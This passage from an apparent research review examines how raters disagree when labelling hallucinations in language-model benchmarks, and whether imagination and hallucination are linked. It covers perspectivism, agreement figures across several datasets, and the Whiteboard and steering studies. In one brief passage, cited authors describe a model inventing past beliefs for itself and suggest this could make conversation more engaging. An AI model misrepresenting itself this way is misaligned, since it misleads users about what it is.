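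Khurana and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism slightly differently. In their definition, weak perspectivism takes account of several perspectives only during labelling, while strong perspectivism also represents them in the model's output. Suppose three raters accept Le Goff's remark and two call it a hallucination. A weakly perspectivist benchmark could record all five votes but still count "acceptable" as the correct answer for a detector. A strongly perspectivist one would require the detector to predict the three-to-two split, or at least to indicate that readers disagree.

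*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) instead treats the distinction as one about truth. In the weak version, a correct answer exists and some raters get closer to it, while in the strong version, several valid answers coexist. This matters for hallucination benchmarks because their builders could record every vote without believing that every vote is correct.

The argument has spread beyond its first advocates. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven major conferences and described a "consensus trap", in which labelling practices treat human disagreement as technical noise. But Basile and colleagues acknowledge that keeping differing labels requires more raters and makes models harder to evaluate, and that some of the variation may still come from error, inattention or negligence.

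### Prescribing a reading or asking for one

Some disagreement depends on the instructions raters receive. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Under prescriptive guidelines, every rater applies the same specified view, so a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own views, so a disagreement may be what the researchers want to record.

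To compare the approaches, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They used the control group to check whether a short definition would be enough.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Apply detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
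| Control | Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given a short definition disagreed as much as people asked for their personal feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them, which suggests that people with brief instructions mostly fall back on their own views.

The prescriptive group's high agreement shows that people can follow detailed rules, not that the rules are good. Aroyo and Welty argue that increasingly precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force raters to give answers they may not believe. They cite a labelling project whose rules treated geographic relations as unchanging. Under those rules, raters could agree perfectly that a sentence saying Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" places her in the capital, even though the natural reading is that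 she had left.

For the clock feature, benchmark designers could set a prescriptive rule that any made-up quotation from a real person is a hallucination, even in fiction. Or they could ask a descriptive question, such as whether the rater would personally feel misled by Le Goff's remark. Either would produce labels with a clear meaning. Röttger and colleagues warn against not choosing between them, because the resulting dataset neither applies one view consistently nor records the range of views in a usable way.

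HaluEval's instructions seem to put raters in a position close to the control group's. They tell raters to apply a standard rather than give an opinion, but the standard is short and doesn't cover requested invention. Yet HaluEval's raters reached a kappa of 0.811. Most of the responses may have left little room for interpretation. Selecting raters for their agreement with the researchers would also have favoured people who already shared the researchers' unwritten assumptions. If so, the labels encode one view of fiction, but nobody outside the project can read or challenge it.

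HaluEval also has too few raters per item to serve as a survey of opinion. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, and HaluEval uses three. If a population is evenly split on an item, three randomly chosen raters will still agree unanimously a quarter of the time.

### Separating errors from variation

It is easier to tell a mistake from a defensible reading when raters explain their labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI* with 500 inference items, chosen from a set on which earlier raters had disagreed. Four trained raters gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all 1,933 explained labels, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense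 for its label.

The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still stood by their explanation. In one item, raters read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and judged whether it followed that they can cost as much as $5. One rater answered that the text contradicts this because it gives the price in cents, not dollars. The rater later rejected this explanation, presumably because a lowest price doesn't set a highest one. Two of the other three raters accepted it, so whether the label is an error depends on whether the original rater's judgment or the other raters' judgment counts.

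| | Different labels kept | Labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Authors' own review | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Peers' review | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

When raters reviewed their own labels, they rejected 129 of the 878, or about 15%, so some of the original disagreement was error by their own later judgment. But many items kept more than one label even after peer review. The rise in alpha needs careful interpretation, because removing labels that most colleagues reject tends to raise agreement whatever the reason for the rejection. The raters' review of their own labels is less open to this problem, although raters may also change their minds because someone else's explanation persuaded them.

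Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that whether raters later rejected their own explanations depended heavily on the rater and hardly at all on the item. Some people seem readier than others to withdraw a judgment, so a stubborn rater's mistakes could pass as legitimate variation. With only four raters, it's hard to say how general this is.

They also found that on ambiguous items, the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high, but the odds of raters rejecting their own explanations were about a third lower. The first figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. The second is more informative because it suggests that people who disagreed on ambiguous items often had coherent reasons and still accepted them months later. Chew and colleagues conclude that lasting differences between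 raters explain the data better than a single shared truth plus noise, but they warn that unequal expertise or shared habits could produce the same statistical pattern.

The same procedure would help with Le Goff's remark. A rater who wrote "Le Goff is a made-up character" would probably withdraw the label after reading a colleague's note that he was a real historian. A rater who wrote "the user asked for a comic feature, and nobody would take this quotation seriously" might well keep it. Explanations can show whether raters who chose the same label did so because they lacked knowledge or because they made a judgment about readers.

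Having raters explain their labels and review one another's explanations wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake. Four raters who trusted the citation to Halloran and Voss could approve one another's explanations and wrongly agree that the starling study was real.

### Whether a study exists is not a matter of perspective

The main objection to perspectivism in hallucination benchmarks is that whether a cited paper exists doesn't depend on what raters believe. Halloran and Voss either published a starling study in 2017 or they didn't. So Aroyo and Welty can't be right about citations when they claim that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement.

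Suppose ten people rate the gravity answer. Seven trust the names and the date, while three search for the study and find that it was made up. If the benchmark keeps the share of raters who chose each label, the study counts as 30% hallucinated. That figure measures how many raters detected the fake, so a more convincing fake would get a lower hallucination score. Majority voting would be even worse, because the study would be labeled genuine. The sensible remedy is to look the study up and correct the seven labels.

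Most perspectivists can accept that factual questions have correct answers. Plank accepts that a single truth makes sense for questions people largely agree on, such as what the capital of Italy is. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* states that even strong perspectivism allows for correct answers in factual tasks. Basile and colleagues go further, calling full objectivity "a mirage" and citing low agreement in medicine, including a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. But doctors may disagree because the slides are hard to read, which wouldn't make the right grade a matter of opinion.

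The objection still leaves perspectivism a good deal of work, because a hallucination label often combines several questions:

| Question | Le Goff's remark | Starling study | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | No | No | Check the records |
| Did the prompt allow the invention? | Unclear | No | Ask the user or write a rule |
| Would readers believe it? | Some might | Many probably would | Test it on readers |
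| How bad would that be? | Opinions differ | Opinions differ less | No record can settle it |

Perspectivism doesn't apply to the first question, whether the study exists. Raters may disagree about how long to search before giving up, but that is a disagreement about evidence. Perspectivism partly applies to the question of permission, because reasonable people can read the same prompt differently until the user or a rule settles which reading to use. Whether readers would believe the remark is a factual question about readers, so a varied panel's answers are useful evidence. Perspectivism applies most strongly to the final question, because raters can agree on every fact and still weigh the harm differently.

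Agreement can vary greatly between questions about the same material. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used human answers to five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political, but 0.48 for whether it was intolerant and 0.38 for whether it encouraged thoughtful reflection. Raters of the clock feature might likewise agree almost completely that Le Goff never made the remark, but disagree about whether to call it a hallucination. A benchmark that collects only the hallucination label would not show that they agreed about the remark.

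## How much raters disagree in existing hallucination datasets

Published agreement figures for hallucination labels range from almost perfect to only moderately better than chance. Much of that range comes from differences in what the raters had to decide and which items they saw, so the figures mean little unless you know both.

### Near-perfect agreement under narrow rules

Some of the highest agreement figures come from Arabic question answering. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task, a competition where research teams build systems for the same data. For one of its two datasets, HalluScore, 17 models each answered 827 questions. Two raters labelled all 14,059 replies, checking each against a verified answer and its evidence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa for each model, ranged from 0.940 to 0.977.

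One question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model replied "In the year 1945". According to the verified answer, Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus that year, so the reply counts as a hallucination because it accepts the wrong university. A rater working from memory could easily miss the error, but having the verified answer leaves little room for disagreement.

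Alansari and Luqman (2026) had also removed many of the questions that people would argue about. For *HalluScore*, they started with 1,500 questions and excluded any that were ambiguous, asked for an opinion or had conflicting answers in reliable sources. They dropped law because the answers vary by country. They also told the models to answer "realistically, briefly, and without additional details", and the models' replies averaged between 5 and 25 words. These choices suit a test of factual recall, but they would have excluded the clock feature, so we can't use the kappa of 0.97 to predict how raters would label it.

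In HalluTruthQA, the competition's other dataset, raters agreed less as the labels became more detailed. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type.

### Longer answers and added arguments

Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) found much lower agreement in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*. They gave a model lists of arguments for and against positions on disputed questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, and had it write neutral responses. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one argument that wasn't on the list. Ten outside raters labelled 274 responses, with five raters for each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for hallucinations and 0.73 for omissions, where the response left out an argument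 from the list.

The raters only compared arguments and didn't have to take a side on abortion, so the controversy probably doesn't explain the 0.60. Deciding when a change of wording amounts to a new argument may be harder. In one of the researchers' examples, "consensus" became "unanimity". They call such cases ambiguous errors, along with responses that drop part of an argument or present an argument for a position as one against it. Omissions may be easier to judge because a rater can tick off each argument on the list.

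Their best detector also did worse on ambiguous cases. It ranked a hallucinated response above a clean one about 95% of the time when the response added a whole argument, but only 85% of the time when the error was ambiguous. Yet the majority vote of the five raters matched the researchers' hallucination labels 90% of the time. A benchmark that published only this 90% figure would hide much of the disagreement among individual raters.

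The gap between 0.60 and HalluScore's 0.94 is too large to be explained by the choice of statistic. The cause is unclear because the two projects also differ in answer length, the raters and the rule.

### SHROOM and the split vote

The 2024 SHROOM competition published the share of raters who saw a hallucination in each item. For the competition, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (*SemEval-2024 Task 6*, 2024) collected 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or define words. Five paid online raters compared each output with a reference text and answered yes or no to "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?"

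Depending on the part of the dataset, 29–32% of items were intermediate cases on which raters split. If hallucination were a clear-cut category, raters would agree on nearly all items. Items also became rarer as the share of raters who saw a hallucination rose, so raters agreed that an output was clean much more often than they agreed that it was hallucinated. Definitions received the most hallucination votes and paraphrases the fewest. In one case, raters disagreed about whether "cigarette" means anything rolled up and smoked or only tobacco.

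Mickus and colleagues looked for careless raters by reviewing 200 labels, half of them from the five people who finished fastest. They could reconstruct a reason for every label, but this test is lenient because a sympathetic reader can do that for most labels.

The small panels are a more serious problem. Even if nine people in ten would give the same answer on every item, panels of five would split three to two on about 8% of items, and at least one rater would dissent on about 41%. The 29–32% is therefore strong evidence of lasting disagreement if it counts only close votes, as "intermediate" suggests, but much weaker evidence if it includes items with a single dissenter. Mickus and colleagues accept that larger panels might have produced fewer intermediate cases.

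### Where an error begins and ends

In the next competition, Mu-SHROOM, raters marked the hallucinated text itself. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, wrote factual questions from Wikipedia pages in 14 languages, had 38 models answer them, and mostly chose answers that appeared to contain hallucinations. At least three raters per answer then highlighted each span of text that Wikipedia didn't support. The soft labels give the share of raters who marked each character, while the majority labels keep only the characters that more than half marked.

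Vázquez and colleagues measure agreement by taking every character that anyone marked and averaging the share of raters who marked it. On the test answers, agreement ranges from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. The three languages with the lowest agreement (English, Spanish and Chinese) also had more raters, and each extra rater can mark characters that nobody else did, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean English is harder to judge. Agreement rose when the researchers recalculated it with fewer raters, but the number of raters didn't explain the whole gap. The measure also never reaches zero. Two raters who mark completely different words still score 0.5, because half the raters marked each character.

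Raters can find the same mistake and still get a mediocre score. The clock feature claims that the ten-hour day "lasted until 1806". Suppose one rater marks "1806", another "until 1806" and a third "lasted until 1806". They have marked 4, 10 and 17 characters, and the longest span contains the other two, so

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{4 + 10 + 17}{3 \times 17} = \frac{31}{51} \approx 0.61$$

If the raters had only had to say whether the sentence contained an error, they would have agreed completely.

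To standardise the spans, Mu-SHROOM's guidelines instruct raters to mark the fewest characters that someone would need to edit or delete to make the answer correct. This gives raters a reason to leave out "lasted until", but it doesn't specify which part of the sentence to repair. Changing 1806 to 1795 would make the claim true, but so would changing "ten-hour day" to "calendar", since the revolutionary calendar did last until 1806. The error lies in the combination of the two phrases, but span marking makes raters assign it to one of them. Two raters who understand the mistake in the same way may therefore mark spans that don't overlap, one choosing "1806" and the other "ten-hour day".

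In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025), who competed in the task, marked the English validation answers themselves and compared their spans with the official majority labels. On average, the characters marked in both versions made up only 43% of those marked in either. Their best annotator reached 48%, while their best automated system reached 57%. They suspected that they had used different sources, and perhaps different guidelines, from the official raters.

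In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had three raters mark and classify the hallucinated spans in each answer in *SHEEP*, a dataset of 20,000 answers about images in four languages. For example, one French answer describes a black sheep grazing, and all three raters classified the error as an invention. But one marked four short phrases, another marked two longer passages, and the third marked the entire answer. Their average pairwise overlap comes to about 0.59.

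Agreement in SHEEP also depended on how the researchers chose the answers. When raters judged whether an answer contained any hallucination, their agreement, measured with a variant of Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 on randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 on answers that people had written with a deliberate mistake. The instructions required writers to make mistakes that were discoverable from the image, which probably made them easier to agree on. Benchmark designers can therefore raise agreement by including more obvious errors.

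The following table compares the datasets. It mixes several statistics, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

| Dataset | Task | Raters per item | What counts as a hallucination | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScore | Short factual answers | 2 | Unsupported claim presented as fact | Kappa 0.940–0.977 |
| HalluTruthQA | Factual answers | 2 | Any false or unsupported detail | Kappa 0.92 |
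| Controversial topics | Neutral responses from supplied arguments | 5 | An argument that isn't on the list | Alpha 0.60 |
| SHROOM | Translations, paraphrases, definitions | 5 | Information the reference doesn't support | Split on 29–32% of items |
| Mu-SHROOM | Spans in factual answers | 3 or more | Text Wikipedia doesn't support | Overlap 0.49–0.87 |
| SHEEP | Answers about images | 3 | Content the image doesn't support | Alpha 0.41–0.57 on presence |

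### Correcting answers instead of marking them

If raters struggle to mark errors consistently, they might do better at correcting them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, using the 150 Chinese test answers from Mu-SHROOM. They recruited 40 people to correct 15 answers each in a word processor that recorded every change, which produced four corrected versions of each answer. For each answer, two people checked facts with Google and two with GPT-4o. The researchers asked them to fix errors but otherwise keep the answer's structure and style. They then treated the deleted text as hallucinated and compared it with the spans the original raters had marked.

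The table shows the average number of tokens (small units of text) counted as hallucinated per answer, depending on how many people had to agree.

| Agreement required | Marking spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195.10 | 269.18 |
| 75% | 87.25 | 225.66 |
| 100% | 30.20 | 156.75 |

Rewriters identified more hallucinated text at every threshold, and their judgments were more consistent. The unanimous total was 58% of the total at the 50% threshold for rewriting, but only 15% for span marking. Average agreement between pairs of people on individual tokens was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for span marking. (Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for rewriting is 79.61%.)

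The 0.462 is surprisingly low, because the Chinese answers had up to six raters each, and six raters who split three to three on every token would still score 0.40. Most answers presumably contained some text that nobody marked, which should have raised the average. The size of the improvement therefore deserves some caution. Four people are also more likely to be unanimous than six, but this probably explains only part of the difference. If people decided independently, adding two more rewriters would reduce the 58% to roughly 44%, still far above 15%.

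It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from rewriting. The original raters could consult only Wikipedia, while the rewriters had Google or GPT-4o, and no group used these better tools to mark spans. Rewriters with Google and those with GPT-4o didn't differ significantly in how long they took or how much text they deleted or added. But participants from outside computer science deleted about 25% more text than those from computer science. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the participants from outside computer science had studied humanities, and many of the questions were about history or art.

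More deleted text doesn't necessarily mean more errors found, either. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film as a director and said it had won the Palme d'Or. A participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but the sentence no longer belonged once the answer named a different film. Someone marking only false statements could reasonably have left it unmarked.

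Having raters rewrite the text could still be useful for fiction, because a correction can show what the rater objected to. One rater might delete Le Goff's joke about the clock ban, while another might keep it but attribute it to an invented historian. The second rater evidently accepts invented quotations, but not when they are attributed to real people. If both had marked spans instead, they might have highlighted the same words.

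Liu and colleagues also tested whether open questions cause more disagreement. They classified 59 of the 150 Mu-SHROOM questions as open because a finite set of names or numbers wouldn't answer them, although the dataset's questions were supposed to be closed. Rewriters added significantly more text to answers to the open questions, but they didn't delete significantly more (p = 0.501), and agreement didn't differ significantly (p = 0.593).

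This doesn't prove that open questions are as easy to agree on, since a study of 150 answers could miss a modest difference. More importantly, "open" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers' example, "What is the history of America?", is broad but still asks for facts. A request for a story is open in another sense, because it allows the model to make things up.

### Why high agreement doesn't make a label valid

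Raters can agree perfectly under a bad rule, as Aroyo and Welty's example about geographic relations showed. The two datasets in the HalluScoring competition have conflicting rules. Under HalluScore's guidelines, raters label an answer "no hallucination" if its main point is correct, and record any false details separately. HalluTruthQA's guidelines count the whole answer as hallucinated if any supporting detail is false. An answer with the right date and a made-up quotation would therefore get opposite labels, even though kappa is above 0.9 in both datasets. The competition combined the two datasets to train detectors, which may have taught the detectors inconsistent rules.

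For creative prompts, a shared rule could produce many wrong labels without lowering kappa. Suppose two raters label 80 factual answers and 20 stories, and count any invented content as a hallucination. They agree that 10 of the factual answers and all 20 stories are hallucinated, and that the rest are clean. Kappa is 1, but if the users asked for those stories and didn't object to the inventions, 20 of the 30 hallucination labels are wrong. Adding raters trained on the same rule wouldn't fix this.

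One HalluScore question is when to beware of vampires, and the verified answer is that you needn't because they aren't real. Like the answer to the vampire question in *TruthfulQA*, this answer suits a test of facts but would be the wrong standard for a role-playing game.

Suppositions raise a similar difficulty. Another HalluScore question is whether doctors recommend sunglasses if the sun rises at sunset. Alansari and Luqman count an answer as a "reality violation", a type of hallucination, if it doesn't point out that the situation is impossible. Their criticism is fair here, since a sunrise at sunset is close to a contradiction. But they want models to check whether a scenario is "logically or physically possible", and a strict rater could apply the same test to the question about birds under doubled gravity. The rater would then count the sound inference that birds would need twice the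 lift as a hallucination unless the model first objected to the premise. Raters could apply this rule very consistently, but it would penalise models for answering the user's question.

Alansari and Luqman, however, don't think every invention is bad. They suggest the term "anthropomorphism hallucination" for answers in which a model makes up human traits or beliefs for itself. For example, when a user asked a model about an opinion it had changed, it replied that it used to think success depended only on hard work. They add that this reply could make the conversation more natural and engaging. A yes/no hallucination label doesn't distinguish this kind of invention from a bad one.

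None of the six datasets in the table asks raters whether the prompt allowed the model to invent, and none focuses on ordinary requests for stories or speculation. Neither their agreement figures nor HaluEval's single kappa can therefore show how often raters would split over Le Goff's remark. SHROOM's 29–32% may be the most useful comparison, because its raters had a reference text and only had to decide whether it supported the output. Raters of a story often have no such text, and they also have to decide what the user would allow. This could easily produce more disagreement, but measuring it would require asking several raters whether the same creative prompts permit invention.

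## What ratings show when the prompt states what may be invented

The Whiteboard benchmark comes close to measuring whether raters think a creative prompt permits an invention. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 language models the same 80 prompts and scored each answer for imagination and hallucination. Every prompt states what is fixed and what the model may make up, so raters have to guess less about what the user wants than they would with the clock feature.

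The project tests the popular idea that imagination and hallucination have the same source. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) found that hallucinated outputs in well-known benchmarks were more story-like and coherent than true ones. In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) trained a model to hallucinate more for artistic purposes, but their evidence that this helps came from informal sessions with ten users. If the idea is right, more imaginative models should also be less trustworthy. Tang and colleagues conclude the opposite and call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination.

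### How Whiteboard scores an answer

The prompts cover eight kinds of task. In the fiction task, the model receives a story outline with a fact sheet, constraints and a list of the people and things it may use. It may invent sensory detail, dialogue and small actions. In the counterfactual task, the model receives one impossible premise and must work out twelve consequences while everything else stays normal. Other tasks include finding unusual uses for an ordinary object, improvising a repair with a limited set of tools and proposing hypotheses from supplied evidence.

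A program computes the scores without a judge model. It uses signals such as how rare an idea is, whether the listed tools could do the job and whether a claim matches the evidence. One version of the imagination score then passes through a "support gate":

$$I_{\text{gated}} = I_{\text{raw}} \times g, \qquad 0 \le g \le 1$$

Here *g* measures how well the answer follows the prompt's rules. Suppose a wild answer has a raw score of 0.9 but a *g* of 0.2, while a modest answer has a raw score of 0.5 and a *g* of 1. Their gated scores are 0.18 and 0.50, so the modest answer ranks higher, although the wild one would rank higher on originality alone.

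Another version, the residual score, also subtracts a multiple β of the average hallucination score for the same kind of task, keeping the result between 0 and 1:

$$I_{\text{resid}} = I_{\text{gated}} - \beta \bar{H}$$

Whiteboard has ten types of hallucination, including unsupported details, impossible physics and mismatched citations. One type includes failure to follow the required output format. In a programming task, for example, a model wrote its reasoning before the structured data the prompt asked for. The scoring program couldn't read the code and recorded a hallucination, even though the answer may have contained no false statements.

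### Where permission ends

In the story "The Broken Compass", visitors have to get out calmly while the lights flicker and the compass stays broken. According to the fact sheet, Priya remembers left and right by touch, and the marble floor has raised cracks. One model had Priya feel the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. Its story received a top narrative score and no mark for unsupported detail, because everything Priya uses is on the sheet.

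In "The Fog Market", Otto can identify coins by weight and has to return a lost coin pouch while fog hides the stall signs. A model had Otto recognise the coins as the ones used at Sima's spice stall. Sima then confirms that the pouch belongs to a regular customer who always buys cumin. Whiteboard flagged both steps. Tang and colleagues explain that Otto can tell a coin's denomination from its weight, but not who spent it or where, and that nothing on the sheet gives Sima a way to know who owns the pouch.

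The contrast is less clear than it looks. Cracks in a floor don't normally lead to the exit, so unless another of the sheet's six facts covers where they go, the model invented the link that solves Priya's problem, just as the other model did for Otto. A stallholder recognising a regular customer's pouch is arguably the more ordinary invention. A lenient rater could also accept Sima's remark as dialogue, which the prompt allows.

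The two counterfactual cases are even harder to separate. In one, every cup remembers the last drink poured into it. A model inferred that people would stop sharing cups, baristas would check a cup's memory before refilling it, and parents would throw away cups that had held allergens. Whiteboard found no violation. In the other, footsteps leave faint glowing marks for a minute, and a model imagined floors that make the glow more or less visible and security systems that detect it. That answer got the top score for both imagination and logic violation, because the prompt forbids any magic beyond the premise.

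A careful rater could reverse both verdicts. A glow is light, which ordinary cameras detect, and ordinary flooring can make a faint light easier or harder to see. The cup premise gives cups a memory without giving anyone a way to read it, so the barista arguably needs extra magic. When the prompt states the permission, raters no longer have to guess whether the model may invent at all, but they still have to decide what follows from the premise, as they did when gravity doubled.

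### What the two raters agreed on

Two raters independently read 6,640 answers and scored each from 0 to 4 for imagination and for unsupported content, which makes 13,280 judgments. (The 79 models could have produced at most 6,320 answers. Since 6,640 is exactly 83 times 80, the raters may have read answers from four other models too, but Tang and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

| | Imagination | Unsupported content |
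|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between raters | 0.712 | 0.759 |
| Scores within one point | 97.7% | 91.1% |

A rank correlation of 1 means that both raters put the answers in the same order. It isn't affected by how strict each rater is, so if one always scored a point higher than the other, the correlation would still be 1 even though they never gave the same score. Agreement within one point is a lenient measure on a five-point scale, since two people choosing scores at random would agree that closely 52% of the time. The raters clearly had similar ideas about which answers contained more unsupported content, but these figures don't show how often they gave the same score.

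The raters also judged whether the prompt allowed the model to add the unsupported content. They decided that it did for between 18.7% and 22.9% of that content, depending on the type of hallucination. They therefore didn't consider roughly a fifth of the content they found unsupported to be an error, which is a substantial share for prompts that spell out what is off limits.

Tang and colleagues report no agreement figure for this licence judgment, although it's the one that matters most for creative prompts. The licence rate can't stand in for one. Suppose two raters each license 20 out of 100 unsupported passages:

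| Passages that both license | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.00 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

The licence rate is 20% in every row, whether the raters agree completely or never license the same passage.

The missing figure also makes the similar rates across types hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues did not find that raters forgave an invented detail in a story more readily than a false citation, and infer that no type of hallucination is especially productive. (Their significance test compared one type, false transfer in analogies, with the others, and gave p = 0.22.) The raters may have been equally strict about every type, or the prompts may have ruled out each type about equally firmly. But the rates would also have been similar if raters were unsure what the prompts allowed and accepted about a fifth of the passages more or less at random.

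### Does imagination oppose hallucination?

Across the 79 models, overall imagination and hallucination scores correlated at −0.41, so models that scored higher on imagination tended to score lower on hallucination. The correlation was also negative on each of the 55 prompts where scores varied enough to calculate one, with a median of −0.63.

Tang and colleagues then correlated seven types of imagination with nine types of hallucination, using three versions of each score. Of the 189 correlations, 23 passed all their statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative. Those 22 come from only nine distinct pairings, because the same pairing can appear once for each version of the score.

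Much of the opposition between imagination and hallucination scores may come from their definitions. In Whiteboard, a high imagination score requires support from the prompt, and hallucination is largely a lack of support. The strongest correlation, −0.81, is between making good analogies, which requires respecting the limits of a comparison, and "false transfer", which means ignoring them. Tang and colleagues describe such pairs as "a single operation read from two sides". They checked for signals that feed into both scores and found that removing their influence changed almost nothing, but the scores in these pairs had no signals in common, so the check couldn't remove their overlap in meaning. The residual score also subtracts hallucination from imagination, which can make a correlation more negative by arithmetic alone.

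Bad answers could have a similar effect, because an answer that goes badly wrong can lose imagination points and gain hallucination points at the same time. Each model answered each prompt once, so some of these failures could be random. Random failures probably aren't the main cause, because the correlation strengthened from −0.33 to −0.72 when 43 of the models answered without random sampling. But some models may break the rules regularly, which would lower their imagination scores and raise their hallucination scores however the answers were sampled.

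General ability also explains a good deal of the overall correlation, which shrank from −0.41 to −0.093 when Tang and colleagues controlled for it. They argue that the control may remove too much, because their measure of ability partly measures imagination, and they note that the 22 negative results survived the same control. Both points are fair, but the overall correlation could still mostly reflect better models being better at both things.

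The differences between models are also small. Models account for 0.41% of the variation in imagination scores, while prompts account for 74.5%. Even after averaging over 80 prompts, only 54 of 1,653 pairs of models had reliably different imagination scores. Tang and colleagues advise against using the scores to rank individual models.

The human ratings give the weakest support. Their correlation is −0.14 (95% interval −0.37 to +0.11), which is compatible with a moderate negative link or with none. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that raters haven't confirmed the strength of the machine result, and suggest that a single 0–4 score may be too coarse to show it.

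The program does track something that people recognise. Its score boundaries were set using one rater's scores, and its scores still correlated with the second rater's held-out scores at 0.71 for imagination and 0.63 for hallucination. But both raters used the same rubric, so they could share any mistake in it, such as treating glow detectors as extra magic.

Some answers in these results score highly for imagination without breaking the prompt's rules, so an imaginative answer doesn't have to be a hallucinated one. There is much weaker evidence for the "antidote" claim that imagination counteracts hallucination.

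### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*. They identified the ten internal components that mattered most to creativity in each of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. To do this, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its average value and recorded how much less creative the model's stories became.

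They then disabled those components in the same way while the models answered trivia questions. Several of these changes improved accuracy clearly more than disabling randomly chosen components did. With one component disabled, for example, Llama correctly placed the solar system's largest volcano on Mars instead of Venus.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared each model's internal activity when it wrote stories from a creative prompt and from a plain one, then used the difference to steer the model towards or away from creativity. Steering one model towards creativity at the strongest setting cut its trivia accuracy from 45.0% to 33.8%, while steering it the other way raised accuracy to 50.0%. The creative direction in the models' activity also resembled the direction that separated wrong trivia answers from right ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama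 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

Because Glazer and colleagues changed the models and observed the effects, this is better evidence about causes than a correlation across 79 models. But the creative prompt also told the models to avoid the obvious story. For example, a story using the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump" was not supposed to be about filling up at a petrol station. The obvious answer to a trivia question is often right, so the adjustment may partly have pushed the models away from obvious answers. The setting that lowered accuracy by 11 points raised the story's "surprise" score, a measure of how much the meaning shifts between sentences, only from 0.079 to 0.083.

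Glazer and colleagues also measured creativity and hallucination on different outputs. They measured hallucination by wrong answers to trivia questions, so the study doesn't show whether more creative stories break their prompts' rules more often. In Whiteboard, both scores come from the same answer.

The two sets of findings can both be true. Suppose two models have a dial like this one (the numbers are invented):

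| Model | Dial | Imagination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 40 | 30 |
| A | High | 50 | 40 |
| B | Low | 60 | 10 |
| B | High | 70 | 20 |

At either setting, the more imaginative model hallucinates less, as in Whiteboard. But raising the setting increases both imagination and hallucination in each model, as Glazer and colleagues would expect. The broader claims conflict, since a mechanism shared by imagination and hallucination within a model makes "antidote" a poor description, and a negative correlation between models doesn't rule out such a mechanism.

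He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, found a similar pattern with temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. They asked factual questions with several right answers and measured creativity by the number of different correct answers. When they raised the temperature of a Llama model, it gave more different correct answers but also made more errors. They also found that larger models tended to be both more creative and more error-prone, which doesn't fit Whiteboard's pattern across models. But they tested only four older models, and only on factual questions.

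Reducing hallucination doesn't always reduce creativity. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied methods designed to reduce hallucination to models writing stories. Having a model question and revise its own draft increased the variety of its wording by roughly 2–8%, while subtracting the predictions of a model's early layers from those of its later ones reduced variety by about 2–8%. Varied wording is a narrow measure of creativity, since a story can use more varied phrases without inventing anything new. Still, these opposite effects make it unlikely that every reduction in hallucination reduces creativity by a fixed amount.

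### Useful and defective hallucinations

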